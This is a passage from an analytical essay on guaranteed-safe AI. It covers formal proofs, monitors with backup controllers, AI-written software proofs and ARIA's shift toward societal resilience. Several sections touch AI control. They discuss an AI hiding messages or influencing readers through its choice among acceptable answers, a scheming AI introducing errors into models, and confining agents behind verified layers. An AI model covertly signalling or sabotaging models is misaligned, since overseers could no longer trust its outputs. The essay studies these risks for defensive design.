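Dickson raises a related problem. Even a correct proof about a machine may not describe the actual machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann's reply is to use cryptographic authentication to tie each proof to a specified system, on hardware that resists tampering. That works well for software, because a digital signature can show that a program is exactly the one the proof covers, but a signature can't show that a pump matches its drawings. Dickson concludes that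 guarantees about physical systems will need intensive and continuing inspection, and Ammann's reply gives little reason to disagree about the physical parts.

### Self-driving cars and open worlds

Some proponents give up the general claim and defend a single application. David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* builds on the software precedent. The car's computer would run a verified microkernel. Above it, simple verified code would block any command from the AI driver that broke a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Engineers would estimate the sensors' failure rates by conventional analysis. Under these rules, a car whose sensors work never causes an accident, provided other road users behave as the rules assume.

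Tom Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, replied that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) defines an open world as one that contains unknown ways of failing and new kinds of objects and behaviour. A self-driving car, for example, meets toddlers, deer, kangaroos and people riding vehicles that weren't on sale a year earlier. To act cautiously, it has to estimate its uncertainty about each of them. Dietterich considers this problem solved for situations like those in the training data, but thinks no system can estimate its uncertainty about new situations perfectly.

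Manheim accepted that this was true in general but denied that it affected the narrower claim. At Dietterich's suggestion, he added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title. Another commenter objected that the road may be slipperier than the car estimates, that the car may misread the road's layout even with perfect sensors, and that real pedestrians don't follow the rules. Manheim answered that engineers already study the first problem, and that no safe driver can rule out being hit by a reckless one. His proposal would probably make cars safer. But it replaces "no accidents" with "no accidents that are the car's fault", and it still relies on estimates for the hardest part, which is whether the car has interpreted the scene correctly.

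Dietterich instead treats safety as something people must keep maintaining. He wants operators to watch for anomalies and near misses after deployment, diagnose them and change the design. The outline of *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) includes the line "Design is never finished". In his comment on Manheim's post, he says that the biggest threat is often budget cuts and staff turnover in the organisation that does the monitoring, which no proof about the car would cover.

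### Monitors and backup controllers

Proponents want monitoring too, with a backup controller ready to take over. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier never has to show that the AI is safe indefinitely:

1. At each step, the verifier predicts where the AI's actions would take the system over the next two steps.
2. If the backup controller could still bring the system back to safety from there, the AI stays in charge.
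3. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at the next step, while recovery is still possible.

This largely answers the objection that proofs about the physical world will hold only for short periods. Each check starts from fresh measurements, so errors in the model don't build up over time. However, the system takes just as many steps over its life, and the model can fail at any of them.

It makes sense to pair a proof that depends on assumptions with a monitor that checks them, and the HACMS helicopter had both. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far when he calls monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right, however, that a guarantee which needs a backup is weaker than the word suggests.

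The design depends on detecting trouble in time and having a safe state to return to. Getting a machine-learning system to recognise when it can't handle a situation is an open research problem, according to *Key Concepts in AI Safety* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A drone can land and a factory can stop, but no backup controller can recall a pathogen after its release or undo a conversation that has persuaded someone to do harm.

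### Why there are so few examples

Dickson argues that a proof that a drone cannot crash, or that a synthesiser cannot make smallpox, would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were practical, someone would already have produced several. He knows of none. Ammann points to useful present or near-future applications in aviation, railways and self-driving cars, and says the work has so far needed too much labour. The lack of examples is better evidence that such proofs are laborious than that they are impossible, since the same argument would have counted against verified kernels in 2008.

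Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois, gives a reason to think that labour isn't the only obstacle. Dodds (2024), in *Proofs in the Wild*, ranks systems by how hard they are to specify:

1. Cryptographic algorithm
2. Operating system
3. Document format
4. Physical system under computer control, such as a nuclear reactor
5. Web browser
6. AI-driven tool for chemical synthesis
7. General conversational AI

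He says industry really has examples of only the first two. He counts HACMS among Galois's successes, and attributes the field's successes partly to choosing unusually favourable targets. Good specifications are mathematically clean, stable over time and agreed by the users, and most real systems have no such specifications.

Galois ran into this at the third level. Its researchers wrote a formal definition of the PDF document format, tested it on millions of cases and worked closely with the PDF industry's association. The definition didn't match what real PDF readers do, and the researchers couldn't use it to decide which differences between the readers were bugs. Dodds concludes that there are almost no tools for systems that are hard to specify. For guaranteed-safe AI, he sees a "big divide between plausible cases and 'science fiction'".

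His comparison of an operating system with a chemistry tool shows what changes between the second level and the sixth. For the operating system, the rule might be that data never flows from a high security level to a low one. Engineers label the data, model each operation in logic, and prove that every operation respects the labels. For the chemistry tool, the rule is that it must not produce chemicals that harm people. That requires a probabilistic model of chemistry and the human body, a definition of harm that reflects law and social convention, and an account of what people could make by combining products that are harmless on their own.

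Ammann replies that a specification can define which states of a particular system are acceptable without capturing everything people value. AI tools can look for gaps in it by generating surprising cases that it allows. This task is easier because it is narrower, and the same is true of the checks that companies now apply to AI agents. *The Great Security Update*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Byron Cook of Amazon's cloud division, describes a service that translates a company's policies into formal rules and checks an agent's outputs against them. The host notes a grey area in the translation from ordinary language. Even with a perfect translation, the check would establish only that, for example, a refund complied with the refund policy. It needs no world model because it doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

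### Narrow domains

Ammann limits the approach to domains that people understand scientifically, that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, and where the result does not depend on what particular individuals do. Electricity grids meet these conditions fairly well, because their physics is well known and the demand of millions of households averages out. Supply chains are a less obvious fit, because in a panic everyone buys the same things at once and average demand no longer predicts what people will buy. Her concession about chatbots excludes the most widely used kind of AI from premise 2.

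Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it matters. He adds that different people often make the two arguments, though Ammann makes both in her reply. She wants to contain AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked her how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of that.

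Her post offers a partial answer. If the AI must prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution is, it can only give that solution or decline, which leaves it at most one bit for a hidden message. This could work for a mathematical problem with a single answer. But most of what people want from an AI, such as a treatment plan or a piece of advice, has many acceptable answers, and the AI could use its choice among them to influence whoever reads it. Designers could instead limit how much information that choice carries, as Ammann suggests, but someone would still have to establish how much is safe.

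## Whether AI can make proofs cheap, and Galois's part in the attempt

Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that human labour has been the main obstacle to proof, and that AI can now supply that labour. Dickson agrees that better AI will probably make proofs easier to find. But he objects, in a passage Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, when people model a system and specify what it should do. He adds that if only a superintelligent AI can do that work, its help will come too late.

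Ammann replies that AI can also help with modelling, and that AI much like today's coding assistants would be enough. An assistant could draft part of a model on an expert's instructions and suggest edits. She doesn't want AI to do all the modelling, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then introduce errors that no proof checker would catch. So even on her account, how fast people can audit the models limits how fast the work can go.

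Ammann cited miniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated mathematics problems, as evidence that AI was learning to write proofs. Success rates on it had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI has since gone far beyond that. The abstract of Dodds's lecture *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* (2026) starts with an AI system that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Six months later, several AI systems working together used Lean to solve an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

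### HighVoltage

Galois has also tried using AI for software proofs. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a Galois researcher reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was surprisingly able to complete many complex proof steps alone. It still needed the researcher to act as a "project manager".

HighVoltage is a more demanding test. The Center for AI, Security and Technology at RAND, an American research organisation, conceived and funds the project. Galois runs it with Math, Inc., a company that builds AI for formal mathematics. Galois' *High Voltage* gives the target as about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that carry out the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers confirm each other's identity and agree on encryption keys. WireGuard is a protocol for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between computers. Commercial VPNs, private 5G networks and industrial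 control systems rely on this code.

The two companies want to prove that the code follows the protocol's specification and is memory-safe. Galois is using the long-established proof assistant Rocq with VST, a mature set of tools for proofs about C. Math, Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean, whose tools for verifying C are newer. If they fail, they will document where the tools or the AI fell short. Only a finished proof would support premise 3, though Galois calls the effort a "win-win" and researchers may benefit either way.

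Verifying 1,200 lines of code at the pace of the seL4 proof would take one person about eighteen months. Galois hopes to do it in days or weeks. Its description of the project includes no results, budget, deadline or list of the proof's assumptions.

Some of the assumptions follow from the choice of tools and target. VST proofs rely on CompCert's definition of C, but Linux distributions build the kernel with other compilers, so users would have to trust those compilers to treat the handshake code the same way. The handshake also runs with full privileges alongside millions of lines of unverified kernel code, and a bug anywhere in that code could overwrite the handshake's memory. On the HACMS quadcopter, seL4 isolated the critical components from Linux. The WireGuard handshake is part of Linux, so even a perfect proof of it would not secure the rest of the machine.

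### Proofs by the million lines

Two larger projects published results in the autumn of 2026. For Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a software library vast numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Developers had already written these tests for OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software.

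Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. The proofs cover 239 tests from 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

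Each theorem covers only one test program, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. The proofs don't cover functions that the test never calls, or the same library compiled for an ordinary laptop, which is a different binary. Claude had to patch some of the code first, and it couldn't prove some other targets at all.

Even within those limits, a library can give wrong answers and still satisfy the theorem, as long as it doesn't crash. Most of these guarantees are therefore closer to the memory safety that Ivory gave the HACMS autopilot than to the functional correctness of seL4. Claude went further in at least one case, proving that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the published standard.

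Google DeepMind tried to prove harder properties of a smaller piece of software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes specifications under human guidance and others search for proofs on their own. Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification. The researchers applied the system to the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, working on the machine code that a phone's processor runs. The properties they proved include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.

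The system found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. But when the researchers ran it on old versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and couldn't complete the proof, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). This check is valuable because it shows that the specifications were strong enough to exclude real mistakes.

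| Work | Code | What the proof shows | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | The kernel meets its full specification | 200,000 | 11 person-years |
| HighVoltage | 1,200 lines of C | The handshake follows its protocol and is memory-safe (planned) | – | Days or weeks (target) |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 compiled test programs | No crash on any input under 64 MB | 180 million | A few weeks |
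| AlphaProof Code | Parts of Signal, as machine code | Secrecy and authentication | 6.5 million | Four weeks |

The times for the AI projects are calendar time, during which many agents could work at once, and they exclude the cost of computing. Lines of proof are also a crude measure, since AI may write longer proofs than an expert would. Still, the seL4 team wrote about 18,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would have taken roughly 10,000 person-years, which is more work than anyone would have hired people to do.

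Demand for proofs may also grow. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and that he would then prefer the AI's code to handwritten code.

### Who writes the specification

In each of these projects, much of the specification already existed in some form. Anthropic took its theorems from tests that developers had written, and the zlib theorem from a published standard. Cryptographers had defined what a secure messaging protocol must do long before DeepMind's agents started work, and WireGuard also has a published protocol. Existing specifications like these are common in cryptography but rare elsewhere.

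In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Dodds illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which aliens threaten to destroy humanity unless it delivers a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Governments would fill warehouses with mathematicians, and Dodds thinks they would succeed, because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler. The job is "not difficult, merely expensive". If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could say what the mathematicians should prove.

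Cheap proofs help with software that people can specify precisely, such as a compiler, but don't solve the problem of specifying a browser. For most software, the nearest thing to a specification is a manual, a slide deck or the program itself, and these often disagree. But people can specify some of the code that everyone's security depends on, and they have verified almost none of it so far because of the expense.

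AI can draft specifications, and Galois uses it to turn documentation, policies and vulnerability reports into formal rules for computer networks. It is less clear how far people can trust such drafts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect several failures in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress the need for experts, but their examples are specific.

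In one case, researchers gave an AI model a deliberately false step to translate into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The AI wrote a theorem in which x had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

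The same thing can happen with software. Another group asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the leading models in that test, specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. In a separate study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

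Human experts also make such mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026), a security firm, reported a rounding error in the specification of libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library. The firm is in an open dispute with the library's developer, but it named the function and line, so anyone can check the claim.

If AI writes the proofs, bad specifications may even become harder to notice. *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), an anonymous summary apparently of Dodds's lecture, explains that people usually arrive at the right specification by struggling with the proof. A statement that is too easy to prove is probably too weak, and one that can't be proved probably doesn't match the code. Someone who writes a specification and gets back a finished proof misses both signs. DeepMind's trial on old, flawed versions of Signal partly substitutes for this experience, but it requires known flaws.

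Another response is to write fewer specifications. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a generator that people define once for a type of task and that then produces a specification for each new case. The company used it to translate material from Rocq into Lean, and reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. Translation suits this approach because the requirement is always that the result mean the same as the original. The requirement that a program not crash is similarly reusable, but a hospital's scheduling system would also need requirements of its own.

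Ammann now sees much the same difficulty as Dickson. She writes in the ARIA thesis that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. That can leave people a lot to check. In the Signal work, Chaudhuri and colleagues report that nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, but that the proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of what each processor instruction does. Those 26,000 lines are three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

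Ammann's programme is therefore funding tools that help people audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. She and Dickson still disagree about how much AI can help with this. The 2026 proofs don't settle the disagreement, because the teams chose targets where people already knew most of what the specification should require.

### How ARIA changed its plans

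ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build Dalrymple's gatekeeper and try it on real problems. It hoped success would help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

One part of the programme, Technical Area 2, was to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, then cancelled the technical area and put the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects will run to completion.

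Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, gives two reasons in the new thesis: frontier AI improved faster than expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA adds that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This matters for the original plan because a gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can get an equally dangerous AI that has no gatekeeper.

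Dickson's warning about timing was therefore partly right. AI that could help write large software proofs arrived, but according to ARIA, openly available high-risk AI arrived before the world had agreed to put gatekeepers around it. ARIA's change of course means the programme will test premise 2 less than originally intended, but it isn't evidence against the premise, because ARIA didn't say that world models had failed.

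The new aim is societal resilience, which means making society harder to damage, regardless of what AI other people release. ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

A continuing call for proposals follows a pattern used in HACMS. Teams work in eight-week sprints, use AI to prove the key security properties of a component under stated assumptions, and then hand it to a central red team. The red team's attacks will be a better test than counting lines of proof, because attackers look for what the specification left out.

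Of these projects, the work on containing AI agents is closest to the original concern about AI. *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* describes the long-term goal as a proof for every layer around an agent, from its permissions through the operating system to the hardware. Such a system would confine an agent much as seL4 confined Linux on the quadcopter, and it would not need a model of the wider world.

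### Galois's links to guaranteed-safe AI

Galois's most direct link is HighVoltage, where an AI policy centre is paying it to test premise 3 on ordinary software. DARPA has funded related work by Galois, including its autopilot in HACMS and later REVERSER, a completed project to automate parts of formal verification.

Galois's *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* proposes to measure how well AI writes proofs, build more unified tools, and use them to secure critical systems, including the infrastructure that AI runs on. Dodds goes further in his lecture abstract, suggesting that AI systems themselves may be the most important software in need of verification, but his writing on specifications gives little reason to think he considers the methods ready.

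The personal links are weaker evidence of a shared position. Kathleen Fisher, who managed HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive. She wrote the managers' account of HACMS with Raymond Richards and John Launchbury, the founder of Galois. These links may help explain why people at ARIA know the HACMS results well, but they don't commit Galois to ARIA's programme or to guaranteed-safe AI.

The 2024 position paper has seventeen authors, and none lists Galois as an affiliation. ARIA's list of 22 theory projects doesn't include Galois either, but that list doesn't cover the eight cybersecurity projects.
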